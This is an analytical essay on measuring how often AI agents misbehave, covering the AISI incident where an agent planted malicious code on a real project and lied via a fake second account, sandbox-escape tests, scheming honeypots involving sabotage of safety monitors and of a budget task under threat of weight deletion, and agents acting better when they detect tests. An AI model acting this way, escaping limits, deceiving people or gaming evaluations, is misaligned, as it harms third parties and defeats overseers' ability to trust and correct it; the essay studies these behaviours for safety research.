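An incident that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed in August 2026 shows how much the operator's records can add. AISI had asked agents to break into a simulated network and find a hidden piece of data. It had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the filters that developers use to block hacking. The agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs (about 21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one of its 35 runs (about 3%).

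In the most serious run, Mythos 5 searched GitHub, a website where programmers share code, for words related to its task. It chose a project unrelated to the test and submitted a change containing malicious code. It also wrote to the project's maintainers under invented names and created a second account to support the change. When a member of the public warned that the change contained malware, Mythos 5 denied it from the first account. It used the second account to claim to have reviewed the code and found nothing wrong, then used the first to thank the second for its "independent verification". A maintainer rejected the change.

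A blog post by Willison (2026) reproduces an AISI diagram that sets these public messages beside a summary of the agent's reasoning. According to the summary, the agent planned to post the second account's comment a few minutes after the first so that the two would not look coordinated. People on GitHub could see the accounts, the code and the comments, and might have guessed that one attacker was behind them. If the project had been a honeypot, its keeper would have had much the same information. The natural but wrong conclusion would have been that a criminal had ordered the attack. Only AISI's records showed that the operator was a government institute and that nobody had asked the agent to deceive anyone.

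It was unclear from the records whether the instructions allowed the attack. AISI acknowledges that it had not told the agents to avoid social engineering (manipulating people to get access). In some runs, a misconfigured prompt also led the agent to believe that the task had no solution within its limits, although agents behaved similarly in some runs with the correct instructions. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, the security expert Schneier (2026) concluded from the published prompt that the models had found loopholes in the rules without breaking any. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute was blunter in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, took the incident more seriously, noting that agents from several developers had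 repeatedly chosen useful routes that their operators had not authorised.

Schneier may be right about the wording of the prompt, but an operator doesn't approve fake identities by failing to mention them. A more informative approach is to make the instructions clearer and see whether the behaviour stops. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) did this with a later OpenAI model in simulated hacking challenges, in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*. The original instructions listed the networks the agent was supposed to attack, which did not include the public internet. In the ten scenarios where the model had misbehaved most in early tests, it tried to deliver malicious code to an outside project in 26 of 50 runs. After the team added the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope", it did so in 4 of 49. Vague limits therefore explain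 most, but not all, of these attacks.

### Replaying the decision

AISI used a similar method to test whether Mythos 5 had misread its situation, since the agent had described the real maintainer as a simulated persona. In a follow-up, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) returned to the moment just before the agent submitted the malicious code. They took the summary of earlier work that a model writes for itself when its memory fills up, and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then either let the model continue, with another AI system simulating the results of its commands, or asked it whether an attack would harm a real person.

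After about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would be harmful and outside the task. But when it continued the task with all 16 additions, it went on with the attack in all 25 runs, counting preparation for an attack as going on with it. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" stopped it in 22 of 25 further runs.

A simple misreading can't explain this, because the model could answer correctly about the same facts when asked. But the results don't show that it knew it was doing wrong while it attacked. In many runs its reasoning didn't mention harm. In others it gave poor reasons for thinking the maintainer wasn't real, such as a settings file for an AI coding tool, which many human programmers have. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, in which a model reaches the conclusions that let it carry on with its task. It lies between misreading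 and knowing excess, so even with excellent evidence, we may not be able to place an act in a single row of the table of explanations.

Claude Opus 4.7 behaved differently in one of the incidents that Anthropic investigated. It recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it was reachable from the exercise's network and had the same name as the fictional target. When researchers replayed the run and added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Both victims' logs would have recorded an unprovoked attack, even though Opus 4.7 was far more responsive to correction than the other model.

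Replays have their own weaknesses. They begin partway through a run, so a model may partly be continuing bad behaviour already in its history. The written reasoning may also leave out what drove the decision. A honeypot keeper can't run replays without the agent's model and history.

### Propensities depend on more than the model

The chance that an agent takes a bait c depends on its harness h and its instructions i as well as its model m, so we can write it as p(m, h, i, c). A honeypot that somehow identified every visitor's model would still give only an average for each one:

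p̄(m, c) = Σ w(h, i) · p(m, h, i, c),

where w(h, i) is the share of that model's visits that used a particular harness and set of instructions. If operators change their prompts, the average changes even though the model is the same.

*AgentMisalignment* examines this dependence with nine evaluations set in realistic deployments. It measures "intent misalignment", in which an agent pursues goals that diverge from its deployer's intentions without being prompted to. It scores everything the agent does in a run, not only the final result. Misalignment correlated with model size, and prompts that gave the agents different personalities exposed widespread vulnerabilities. An operator can thus change an agent's propensities by describing its character in a prompt that a honeypot keeper would never see.

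Instructions can matter more than the choice between two models. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated challenges. GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 32% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%, a gap of 25 percentage points. Adding a sentence about scope to the instructions reduced GPT-6 Astra's rate by 44 points, from 52% to 8%, although the team tested this on scenarios chosen for their high rates, which left more room for a fall.

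The harness can also affect an agent's behaviour in unexpected ways. In the same ten scenarios, GPT-6 Astra asked its user for permission to do something specific in 82% of runs. No user was present, and the harness always sent the same automatic reply, telling the agent to proceed using its best judgement. The model treated this as permission in 44% of runs, sometimes after noting that the message was probably automatic. It might have stopped if the harness had answered "no" or waited for a person. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked, so changing the reply would not have affected them.

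An agent's behavior can also depend on how recently it read an instruction. Anthropic replayed Mythos 5's attack from one of the company's own incidents, adding a reminder to interact only with the systems named in the task. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, in 55% when it had taken one more step, and in 40% when it had taken three. An agent that reaches a decoy after hours of work may therefore behave worse than one that has just received the same instructions.

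Agents with different dispositions can also produce similar results. Neither GPT-5.5 nor Claude Opus 5.5 tried to deliver malicious code in any of Järviniemi and colleagues' simulated challenges. Opus 5.5's main stated reason for holding back was that an attack would be harmful or outside the task, though it may also have suspected a test. GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, such as the difficulty of carrying out the attack, so it might well go further without them. Evaluators therefore can't assume that an agent that didn't take the bait objected to taking it.

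### Bait that only disobedient agents would take

*Honeypots for AI Agents* proposes planting false credentials where a rogue agent would look, and predicts a false-positive rate near zero because a fake machine has no legitimate use. That may hold inside a company, but on the open internet a thief could tell an agent to steal credentials. An agent that took the false ones would be following instructions, so it would be a false positive in a study of disobedience.

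In *We need (a lot) more rogue agent honeypots*, Ozyrus tries to solve this by proposing bait that is valuable to a runaway agent but of little use to people or businesses. The formula for the obedient share of takers can test this idea. The table keeps the assumption that 5% of visitors are under orders to attack.

| Bait | Taken by agents under orders | Taken by others | Takers that were obeying |
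|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary key | 90% | 2% | 70% |
| Of some use to criminals | 20% | 2% | 34% |
| Of almost no use to criminals | 4% | 2% | 10% |
| Of almost no use to anyone | 4% | 0.2% | 51% |

Bait of little use to criminals would help a great deal, but only if it still attracted disobedient agents. If both groups lose interest, most of the benefit disappears, and the honeypot's operator needs many more visitors to see even one take the bait.

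The main objection is that an operator may want the same things a runaway agent wants. Criminals, for example, would want most of the bait on Ozyrus's list. One response is to watch what the visitor does with the bait. A visitor that takes over a decoy server and starts mining cryptocurrency is probably working for a criminal. One that installs a copy of its own harness and model looks more like a runaway agent, but a person could have ordered that too. Ozyrus mentions that some people are eager to let agents loose. If an operator had told an agent to copy itself and survive, the agent might be very dangerous, but taking the bait would not show that it had disobeyed anyone.

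A forbidden shortcut to a dull goal would be less useful to criminals. For example, a decoy website could hide a shop's opening hours from visitors while exposing a staff key that unlocked only that page. Few criminals would want the key, but an agent looking up the opening hours for a user might be tempted to use it, as Tencent's agents were by leaked map keys. The weakness of this bait is that the user wants the answer and may not have said which methods the agent could use to get it. The bait would exclude most agents ordered to attack, but not those with unclear instructions.

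The keeper could reduce that ambiguity by showing a random half of visitors a notice beside the key that it belongs to staff and no visitor may use it. Agents under orders to attack would presumably ignore the notice, so any drop in the rate of taking the key would come from agents without such orders. In the earlier example, suppose the notice reduces the rate among agents without orders from 2% to 0.5%. The overall rate then falls from 6.4% to 5.0%. The keeper would learn, without knowing anyone's instructions, that at least 1.4% of all visitors had no orders to attack but would take the key if there were no notice.

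Researchers would need about 4,100 agents in each group for an 80% chance that a difference that small would be statistically significant. Palisade's honeypot has recorded only fourteen potential agents. The agents would also have to believe the notice, which comes from a stranger and carries less authority than the scope sentence that Souly and colleagues put in the user's own message. And the difference would reflect only the agents that stop when they read a clear prohibition. An agent that understood the notice, had no orders to steal and took the key anyway would be the strongest case of misalignment, but researchers could not use the log to tell it apart from an agent obeying a thief.

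## Laboratory propensity evaluations

In a laboratory propensity evaluation, the evaluator writes the agent's instructions and so knows that they didn't come from a thief. The evaluator also chooses the model, the harness and what the agent will find, and counts every run, including those in which the agent doesn't take the bait. The share of runs in which it does is a direct estimate of the propensity p(m, h, i, c) for that model, harness, set of instructions and bait. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both published tests of this kind in 2026. DeepMind calls its tests honeypots, and news reports use the word for Anthropic's too, although the evaluators run all the agents themselves.

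### How Siren works

Anthropic uses a test called Siren to study what agents do when they can get out of a sandbox, the isolated environment they run in. In *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) explain that sandboxes sometimes have weaknesses that are hard to anticipate, and that more capable models are better at finding them. In Siren, an agent gets a routine task in a sandbox that the researchers have deliberately weakened, and something outside the sandbox would help it finish.

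*Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*, an article by 杨 (2026) on the Chinese technology site DoNews, lists the kinds of isolation used in these 26 sandboxes. They range from Linux namespaces, which limit how much of the machine is visible to a program, to containers and full virtual machines. All of the sandboxes run inside a second, hardened sandbox with no connection to the real internet, so an agent that escapes the first can't harm anybody. The bait may be a file, a credential or a simulated internet service.

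The task descriptions add temptation. Some set a deadline or warn of the consequences of failure, and others instruct the agent to search thoroughly or give it broad authority over its machine. None instructs the agent to leave the sandbox or permits it to use anything outside. *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the combinations produce more than 1,700 fixed scenarios, so every model faces the same test. Anthropic ran six of its models without its products' safeguards.

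Siren distinguishes three acts:

- reaching outside, when the agent accesses or tries to access something beyond the sandbox
- use, when it makes use of what it finds there
- misaligned use, when no reasonable reading of the task would allow that use

Suppose an agent has to repair a backup job but lacks the password. Listing a folder outside the sandbox counts as reaching outside it, and copying a password from that folder into the job counts as using what it found. Using the password is misaligned if the agent was told to "use only the account we gave you", but might be excusable if it was told to "use any credentials on this machine".

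### How often the models took the bait

The results differ greatly between the older and newer models. Faisal also reports a separate escape evaluation, with more than 1,800 scenarios, that counted how often models used outside material.

| Model | Reached outside in Siren | Misaligned use in Siren | Used outside material in the separate evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | — | 25.8% | 39% |
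| Mythos 5.1 | — | 12.7% | — |
| Mythos 5.2 | 21–32% | 0.6–1.6% | 3.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 21–32% | 0.6–1.6% | 3.3% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 21–32% | 0.6–1.6% | 5.1% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 21–32% | 0.6–1.6% | — |

The ranges cover the four newest models as a group. Dividing one range by the other suggests that between 2% and 8% of the scenarios in which these models reached outside their sandboxes ended in misaligned use. The choice of measure therefore changes the result more than tenfold. Slashdot's *Anthropic Created a Honeypot To Lure AI Agents Into Misbehaving* (2026) reproduces a Wired report that the newer models "fell for the honeypot" 0.6 to 1.6% of the time. That is true of misaligned use, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the agents stayed in their sandboxes the rest of the time.

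The gap between generations is too large to be an accident of sampling, but the differences among the newest models may not be. If each model ran each scenario once, 0.6% is about 10 scenarios and 1.6% is about 27. These are not 1,700 independent trials, because an average of 65 scenarios share each sandbox, and a model that misuses one weakness may do so whenever it meets it. A standard correction for such grouping gives an effective sample size of

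n_eff = n / (1 + (k − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of scenarios, k is the number in each group and ρ is the correlation within a group. If ρ were 0.1, the 1,700 scenarios would carry as much information as about 230 independent ones. The 95% interval around 0.6% would then run from about 0.1% to 2.7%, which includes 1.6%. For Mythos 5.1 it would be about 9–18%, still well above every newer model.

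Anthropic has not fully established why the newer models do better. Oscar O'Rahilly, who helped develop Siren, told Wired that the company had added training on respecting boundaries, through example data and a few reinforcement learning environments, and that this "could be a driving factor". He also said that models reason about whether to give in, which may help the more capable ones. If training explains the improvement, how far it extends depends on how closely the training environments resemble Siren. A model that has learned not to escape weak sandboxes might still use a stranger's map key. The newer models also did much better on the separate evaluation, which is some reassurance, but that evaluation was also about escaping from sandboxes.

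### Which instructions mattered

Evaluators control the instructions, so they can change one part and rerun the same scenarios. Faisal reports the effect of several such changes on how often models reached outside.

| Change | Effect on reaching outside |
|---|---|
| Remove deadlines and warnings about failure | At most 6 percentage points |
| Remove broad authority, or orders to search thoroughly | Down 23–26 points in five of six models |
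| Name the type of sandbox and state six rules | Down by 68–96% of the original rate |
| Add a tool for reporting weaknesses | Down 7–33 points |
| Rules, reporting tool and auto mode together | Falls to 0–3.7% of scenarios |

Deadlines had surprisingly little effect, given that pressure seems an obvious reason to cut corners. The agents responded much more to wording that could be read as permission. An agent told that it controls the machine and must look everywhere has some excuse for looking beyond the sandbox, which may be why reaching outside it so often did not lead to misaligned use.

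One of the six rules told the agent to "stop and say so when the task needs something you were not given". 杨 reports that with the rules in place, the newest models reached outside in about 2% of scenarios or fewer. A fall from 21% to 2% is already a cut of 90%, so the smallest cut, 68%, must belong to one of the two older models. The reporting tool works like the rule about stopping, by giving an agent that finds a weakness an alternative to exploiting it or giving up.

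Auto mode, which Anthropic also uses in its products, checks each action before the agent carries it out. Cross (2026), in *AI Agent Escapes Hit 32% Without Guardrails*, reports that auto mode blocked the first command to read or fetch restricted material in 96–100% of the misaligned cases. Those figures come from offline replays of recorded runs, in which an agent can't respond to a block by trying another route. The combined test still supports them, since misaligned use fell to zero in five models and to 0.1% in Mythos 5, which would be one or two scenarios, when all three measures were in place.

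### DeepMind's honeypots in real code

DeepMind tests for scheming, which means covertly pursuing a goal the developer did not intend, for example by weakening a safety monitor while appearing to tidy its code. *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity* (Krakovna, Lindner and colleagues, 2026) used coding tasks in Google's alignment research codebases. These tasks already offered opportunities for sabotage, so the team did not plant any vulnerabilities, according to the company's accompanying post, *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*.

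In some tasks a model reviews a series of changes to safety software, corrects mistakes and suggests improvements. In others a coding agent adds a feature, working in a sandbox with the usual developer tools. In one review task, the changes include an upgrade to the model that monitors for scheming. A misaligned model might realise that the monitor checks models like itself and find an excuse to reverse the upgrade. An aligned model would have no reason to do that, so the task comes closer than most of Ozyrus's suggestions to bait that only a misaligned agent would want. The evaluators also know that no operator has ordered the sabotage.

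The team tested three Gemini models, first with the tasks alone and then with extra prompts. Some prompts gave the model a hidden goal, such as winning legal personhood for language models. Others encouraged "agency", meaning awareness of its own situation or determination to reach a goal.

Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar (2026) built a broader but less realistic test called Gram, in which an auditing model simulates the agent's surroundings. Some of Gram's 17 starting scenarios give the agent a motive to protect itself or gain power. In the others, sabotage would serve a legitimate goal in a way the user did not intend. The auditor either just observes the agent or tries to provoke misbehaviour.

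*AutoHoney*, another DeepMind project, automated the creation of honeypots and placed them in four production codebases. It used "prompted model organisms", ordinary models given a conflicting goal for study. The goal came from the standing instructions, planted documentation or cues in the code itself. The researchers varied the goal, the severity of the threat to it, and the scope and urgency of the task.

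| Test | Condition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Codebase honeypots | No extra prompt | No scheming by any of the three models |
| Codebase honeypots | Agency prompt, no hidden goal | Scheming with 2 of 10 prompts, by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview only |
| Codebase honeypots | Hidden goal, with or without an agency prompt | Some scheming and attempted sabotage |
| Gram | Auditor watches | Misbehaviour in about 2–3% of scenarios |
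| Gram | Auditor provokes | Up to 8% |
| Gram, one budget task | Text threatens to wipe the model's weights | Sabotage in 6.2% of runs |
| Gram, the same task | Threat removed | 0.2% |
| *AutoHoney* | Goal, threat or task scope varied | Large differences in scheming |
| *AutoHoney* | Urgency varied | Little difference |

A result of no scheming means little if the test could not have detected any. So Krakovna and colleagues checked that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, when given hidden goals and agency prompts, schemed more often than usual in every honeypot. It did so most in the tasks about monitors for models like itself, where a schemer would have the most to gain. Honeypots on the open internet have no such check, because nobody can send in an agent known to be misaligned in the relevant way and see whether the honeypot detects it. The check is imperfect because a model acting out a goal from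 its prompt may be less subtle than one with a goal of its own, so a test that catches the first could miss the second.

Even a sensitive test can miss rare behaviour. If a model sabotaged one task in 10,000, a thousand test runs would have a 90% chance of showing no sabotage. If a company gave the same model a million comparable tasks, the model would sabotage about a hundred of them.

*AutoHoney* estimates the chance that a model schemes when it has both a conflicting goal and an opportunity. Almost any goal produced substantial scheming, even promoting mechanical pencils, so the content of the goal mattered less than having one. That is worrying for operators who give agents strong goals, or whose code contains documents that an agent could mistake for one. But the results don't show how often models acquire such goals without a researcher's help. Krakovna and colleagues' unprompted condition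 gives the model only the opportunity, so it is the better guide to what a Gemini model would do on an ordinary task of that kind.

For the budget task in Gram, an investigating agent rebuilt the scenario in a fixed form, repeated it until the misbehaviour recurred reliably, and then removed pieces of text to see which ones affected the behaviour. A reader commenting on DeepMind's post asked how much of Gram's signal came from particular trigger phrases rather than from misalignment. One of the researchers answered that a model so sensitive to trigger phrases effectively has a misalignment problem, because people will never avoid all of them. That seems right as a judgement of the model, but the harm the model does in use depends on how often operators write such phrases. Lindner and colleagues found that sabotage tended to fall close to zero as they made the scenarios more realistic and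 removed the nudges.

### Laboratory tests and field honeypots compared

| | Laboratory test | Honeypot on the open internet |
|---|---|---|
| Agents sampled | Models and harnesses the evaluator selects | Whichever agents arrive and are detected |
| Denominator | Every run | At best, the visitors that saw the bait |
| Instructions | Written by the evaluator | Unknown |
| Repeatability | The same scenario, with one thing changed | Each visit happens once |
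| Realism | Invented or adapted tasks | Real tasks and operators, often a crude decoy |

Laboratory evaluations are better on three of these points, which are the ones needed to calculate a rate and explain it. Siren could show that permission mattered more than deadlines only by running the same scenarios with different text. A honeypot keeper who saw many visits from agents under deadlines could not tell whether the time pressure had affected their behavior.

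Field honeypots sample agents that no developer would think of testing. Siren tested six Claude models, in conditions that Anthropic chose and without the safeguards that customers' agents have. Its rates don't measure the behavior of an open-weight model that a criminal has retrained, or of a new harness assembled from other people's code. A honeypot can encounter such agents, and although its operator may learn only that one exists and what it did, a laboratory test of Claude would not reveal even this much.

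Laboratory evaluations can be more realistic than honeypots in some respects. A visitor to a honeypot has a real operator and a real purpose, but a fake login prompt that answers a few commands is a poor imitation of a server. DeepMind's agents worked in code that the company uses, on tasks much like those it gives to AI systems internally. The setup was artificial mainly because nobody needed the result. Siren's weakened sandboxes are less natural, because each one combines a weakness, a task that needs something and a convenient reward, which may rarely occur together in ordinary work.

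### From a conditional rate to a deployment rate

Siren's figures are conditional rates, giving the chance of misaligned use when an agent is already in a weak sandbox with useful bait outside. A deployment rate is instead the share of all ordinary sessions in which an agent does something misaligned. According to 杨, Anthropic stresses that the results come from a specific test environment and should not be read as the probability of harm in real use.

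If each session contains at most one kind of temptation, the two rates are related by

R = Σ e_j · p_j,

where R is the deployment rate, e_j is the share of sessions that contain temptation j, and p_j is the rate at which the agent gives in to it. A laboratory test estimates p_j. The next table uses invented values of e for a single kind of temptation and counts the misaligned acts in ten million sessions. The conditional rates are 1%, which is typical of the newest Claude models in Siren, and Mythos 5's 25.8%.

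| Sessions with the temptation | Acts at a 1% rate | Acts at a 25.8% rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 26 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 258 |
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 25,800 |

A well-behaved model that meets temptation in one session in 100 can do more total harm than a badly behaved one that meets it in one in 10,000. This could happen in practice because a weakness tempts only an agent that notices it, and more capable models notice more. Anthropic describes the same trade-off in an engineering post, reporting that its newer models make fewer obvious errors but are better at finding routes that nobody thought to forbid. The company has seen Claude models "helpfully" escape a sandbox to finish a task, so such temptations occur outside tests, though the post doesn't establish how often.

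In Anthropic's records of real incidents, the rate of misaligned actions depends heavily on which runs are counted. In the AISI test examined in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in about one run in five. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which the company believed Claude could have obtained internet access. The search found three break-ins, or one in 47,000. The company's later, wider search covered 481 million transcripts with four break-ins among them, or one in 120 million. The counts are not strictly comparable, since the models differed and AISI also counted lesser acts. But much of the drop between the two searches is because 98% of the 481 million transcripts showed no sign of internet access.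 None of the three figures is a deployment rate, because the transcripts came mostly from tests and training.

The measured rate also depends on the mix of scenarios. Suppose a model misbehaves in 30% of scenarios that give it broad authority and in 5% of those that don't. A test with equal numbers of each would produce a rate of 17.5%. If only a tenth of real operators grant such authority, the rate in otherwise similar real sessions would be 7.5%. An evaluator can correct for this by reweighting the results, but only if it's known how often real operators grant broad authority.

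To turn Siren's results into a deployment rate, a developer or operator would need several facts about a random sample of real sessions:

- how many ran in a sandbox with a weakness that the agent could have found
- how many of those had something useful within reach outside
- how many involved a task that the agent could not finish with what it had been given
- what the instructions said about authority and limits
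- whether auto mode or another safeguard was running

Transcripts would supply the last three fairly easily. The first two are harder, because a transcript shows a weakness only if the agent came across it. The company would have to inspect the sandboxes directly, perhaps by scanning a sample of them for the 26 weaknesses that Siren uses.

An operator could avoid some of this work by placing harmless bait in a random sample of its own agents' sessions. The tasks, instructions and safeguards would be real, and the operator would know how many agents had encountered the bait. The result would still be a conditional rate, because the operator supplied the temptation, but it would not depend on an evaluator's guess about what ordinary work looks like.

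### Tests by outsiders

Outsiders can run many of these tests on other companies' models. Anyone with access to a model's public interface can supply a harness, a weakened sandbox and some bait, and so become the agent's operator during the test. Apollo Research's *More Capable Models Are Better At In-Context Scheming* (2025) used a similar approach with its own scenarios, and compared runs in which the instructions strongly pushed a goal with runs that had no such push. More capable models schemed more often, although the rates varied a good deal between tasks.

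In Siren, by contrast, newer models behaved better. The two tests measure different behaviour, and Anthropic had trained its newer models to respect boundaries. Running Siren's scenarios on other developers' models, some with such training and some without, would help separate the effect of training from that of capability.

Some parts of a test depend on the developer's cooperation. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), at the UK AI Security Institute, tested whether GPT-5 and three Claude models, one of which Anthropic had not yet released, would sabotage safety research while working as assistants in a simulated AI laboratory. The team could read the full reasoning of the Claude models but not that of GPT-5. Without the reasoning, an evaluator can still count acts of sabotage but has much less evidence about whether the agent misunderstood its task.

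An outsider also has to imitate the developer's working environment. One of the DeepMind researchers notes that the institute adapted publicly available code to resemble Anthropic's, whereas DeepMind could use its own code directly. Outsiders can also help by asking for records. Anthropic found the transcripts containing its fourth break-in while preparing material for METR, an independent evaluation organisation.

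Testing a model is easier than testing another company's agent. If the agent is a product on sale, such as a coding assistant, an outsider can buy access and give it a task in a baited sandbox. That test would include the vendor's harness, hidden instructions and safeguards, so it would be closer to ordinary use than Siren's runs. But many agents work only for the organisation that built them, and only that organisation can test them or allow someone else to. An outsider can't give a task to a bank's invoice checker, for example, and could not have rerun Tencent's agents with clearer rules about other people's keys.

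## Whether agents recognise the trap, and what changes when they do

A laboratory test predicts how an agent behaves in deployment only if the agent behaves the same way in both settings. It may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for an agent's belief, stated or not, that it is in a test. "Belief" here is shorthand for whatever the agent treats as true in its reasoning, answers and actions.

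Agents can find clues about an evaluation even in sandboxes built to hide them. AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* describes an agent built on OpenClaw that identified the institute by name from inside a sandbox. The agent also inferred the identity of one human operator and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research, despite AISI's initial countermeasures.

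### Three different suspicions

Suppose an agent needs a database password and comes across one in an unprotected file. It might suspect any of three things:

- the file is a honeypot, left by a defender to catch intruders
- the whole job is a test, and someone will judge how the agent behaves
- nothing it is touching is real, so nobody can come to harm

An agent that suspects a honeypot has a reason to leave the file alone even if it doesn't object to theft, because opening the file may raise an alarm. An agent that suspects a test has a reason to do what it thinks the evaluators want. In a test of honesty that means leaving the password, but in a hacking exercise it may mean taking it. An agent that thinks nothing is real may do things it would otherwise refuse as harmful.

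An agent can hold one of these beliefs without the others. In the incident described earlier, Claude Opus 4.7 thought its target was a real company and also that the company was part of an exercise. An agent may also know it is in a test without knowing what the test measures. Apollo Research found that models consistently recognised some of its tests as artificial, but did not seem to realise which behaviours its tests of covert subversion were measuring.

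### Ways of measuring suspicion

The simplest way to measure how often agents recognise the trap is to read the reasoning they write as they work and count the runs in which they mention a test. Apollo Research's *Claude Sonnet 3.7 (often) knows when it’s in alignment evaluations* quotes the model writing, "This seems like a test of ethical behavior". In one version of a test for deliberate underperformance, the model mentioned an evaluation up to 33% of the time.

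The rate at which agents write that they suspect a test is a lower bound on awareness, because an agent can suspect a test without writing it down. When Apollo Research showed Sonnet 3.7 a transcript of a test and asked what the conversation was for, the model almost always answered correctly that it was a test of alignment. But the model may not have known this during the test, since the question itself prompts suspicion and a finished transcript contains more clues than an agent has halfway through a task.

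Researchers can also stop a run partway through and ask the agent what it thinks is going on, though the wording of the question affects the answer. When Anthropic asked Claude Mythos 5 whether its actions might be doing real harm, it acknowledged the possibility in 13% of its answers. The figure rose to 27% when the researchers described the exchange as a private note that its operators would not read.

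A third method examines activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. One tool turns them into a description in ordinary language, and another measures how closely they resemble the activations that usually come before a particular word. Neither tool relies on what the model writes. But the first tool's descriptions sometimes include made-up details, and the second only gives scores for single words, so Anthropic takes a result more seriously when both tools agree.

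Activations can reveal suspicion that an agent never states. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses figures from Anthropic's own audits, in which an investigator used tools for reading activations to review each transcript and a judge then scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 means that awareness of a test affected something the model did. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or higher in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. A lower score can still mean that the model was aware of a test, so the share of Mythos 5.2 transcripts with any awareness could be well above 43%.

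The last method is to rerun a scenario with more or less realistic details and see whether the agent acts differently. Of the methods, this comes closest to testing whether suspicion matters, which is what an evaluator wants to know. If the agent acts the same, it may not care whether the scenario is real, or the new details may have failed to convince it. Researchers need one of the other methods to tell which.

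### Better behaviour under observation

Awareness would not distort a measurement if the agent behaved the same way without it. cheema complains that Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2 gives little idea of how much awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The 43% figure doesn't show this either, because awareness could have affected the model's choice in either direction, leading it to refuse to cheat or to attack a target it took for a fake.

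A small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gives an idea of how much recognising a honeypot could change an agent's behaviour. The experiment added one line to the prompt of a honeypot task on which two Claude models often cheated, telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

| Model | Cheated without the line | Cheated with the line |
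|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The line had little effect on the older model's cheating but cut the newer model's by about four-fifths. An estimate of the effect from one model may therefore be useless for its successor, even if the two are closely related.

peralice also ran Fable 5.2 on a larger set of honeypot tasks, where it cheated about 10% of the time on average, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5. It would be natural to conclude that Fable 5.2 was the more honest model. But on an ordinary programming task that happened to have an exploitable flaw, Fable 5.2 did cheat. The low rate may partly reflect a talent for spotting honeypots. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative, and one ordinary task is a thin basis for comparison.

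DeepMind's *AutoHoney*, which generates honeypots in production code, also found that agents usually schemed less when they were aware of the trap. Agents rarely showed awareness in DeepMind's hand-built codebase honeypots, perhaps because they were working in real code. This leaves less of an awareness effect to correct for, though agents may have had suspicions they did not reveal.

Evidence from Siren, Anthropic's test of sandbox escape, points in the other direction. One of its authors has remarked that Claude behaves better when it thinks a scenario is real, which would mean that suspicion raises the measured rate of misbehaviour. The two results are compatible if the agents suspected different things. The line that peralice added warned the model that someone was measuring its behaviour. An agent that merely thinks its surroundings are fake hasn't been warned of this, and may conclude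 that its actions don't matter.

### Correcting a rate for awareness

Suppose that an agent misbehaves in 4% of test runs. In 40% of the runs it is aware of the test, and in those it misbehaves only 1% of the time. The overall rate, m, is a weighted average:

m = a · m_A + (1 − a) · m_U,

where a is the share of aware runs, and m_A and m_U are the rates of misbehaviour in aware and unaware runs. Solving for the unaware rate gives

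m_U = (m − a · m_A) / (1 − a) = (4% − 0.4 × 1%) / 0.6 = 6%.

Out of 1,000 runs, the agent would misbehave in 40. Four of these would be among the 400 aware runs and 36 among the 600 unaware ones, so it would misbehave in 6% of unaware runs.

The correction is too small if the evaluator fails to identify some of the aware runs. If the agent mentions its suspicion in only half of them, the evaluator will count 200 runs as aware, with two cases of misbehaviour. The other 800 runs contain 38 cases, so the misbehaviour rate in unaware runs will appear to be 4.75%.

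A more serious problem is that aware and unaware runs may differ in other ways. The evaluator wants to know how often the agent would have misbehaved if it had been unaware in every run. That rate is 6% only if the agent, when unaware, would have misbehaved as often in the 400 aware runs as it did in the other 600. Suppose the agent recognised the crudest scenarios, and these offered so little temptation that it would have misbehaved in only 1% of them anyway. The 400 runs would still have produced four cases without its suspicion, and the right figure would be 4%. Suppose instead that it became suspicious because the bait was implausibly attractive, and that it would have taken such bait 15% of the time if it had trusted the scenario. The 400 runs would then have produced 60 cases instead of four, and the right figure would be 9.6%.

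Causation may also run the other way, if the suspicion is motivated reasoning of the kind described earlier. Many runs would then contain both suspicion and misbehaviour, even though the suspicion did not cause it.

Random assignment deals with most of this. The evaluator makes half of the runs more realistic, chosen at random, and compares the two halves. In the example, suppose the extra realism lowers awareness from 40% to 10% and raises misbehaviour from 4% to 5.5%. The effect of awareness is

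(5.5% − 4%) / (0.40 − 0.10) = 5 percentage points.

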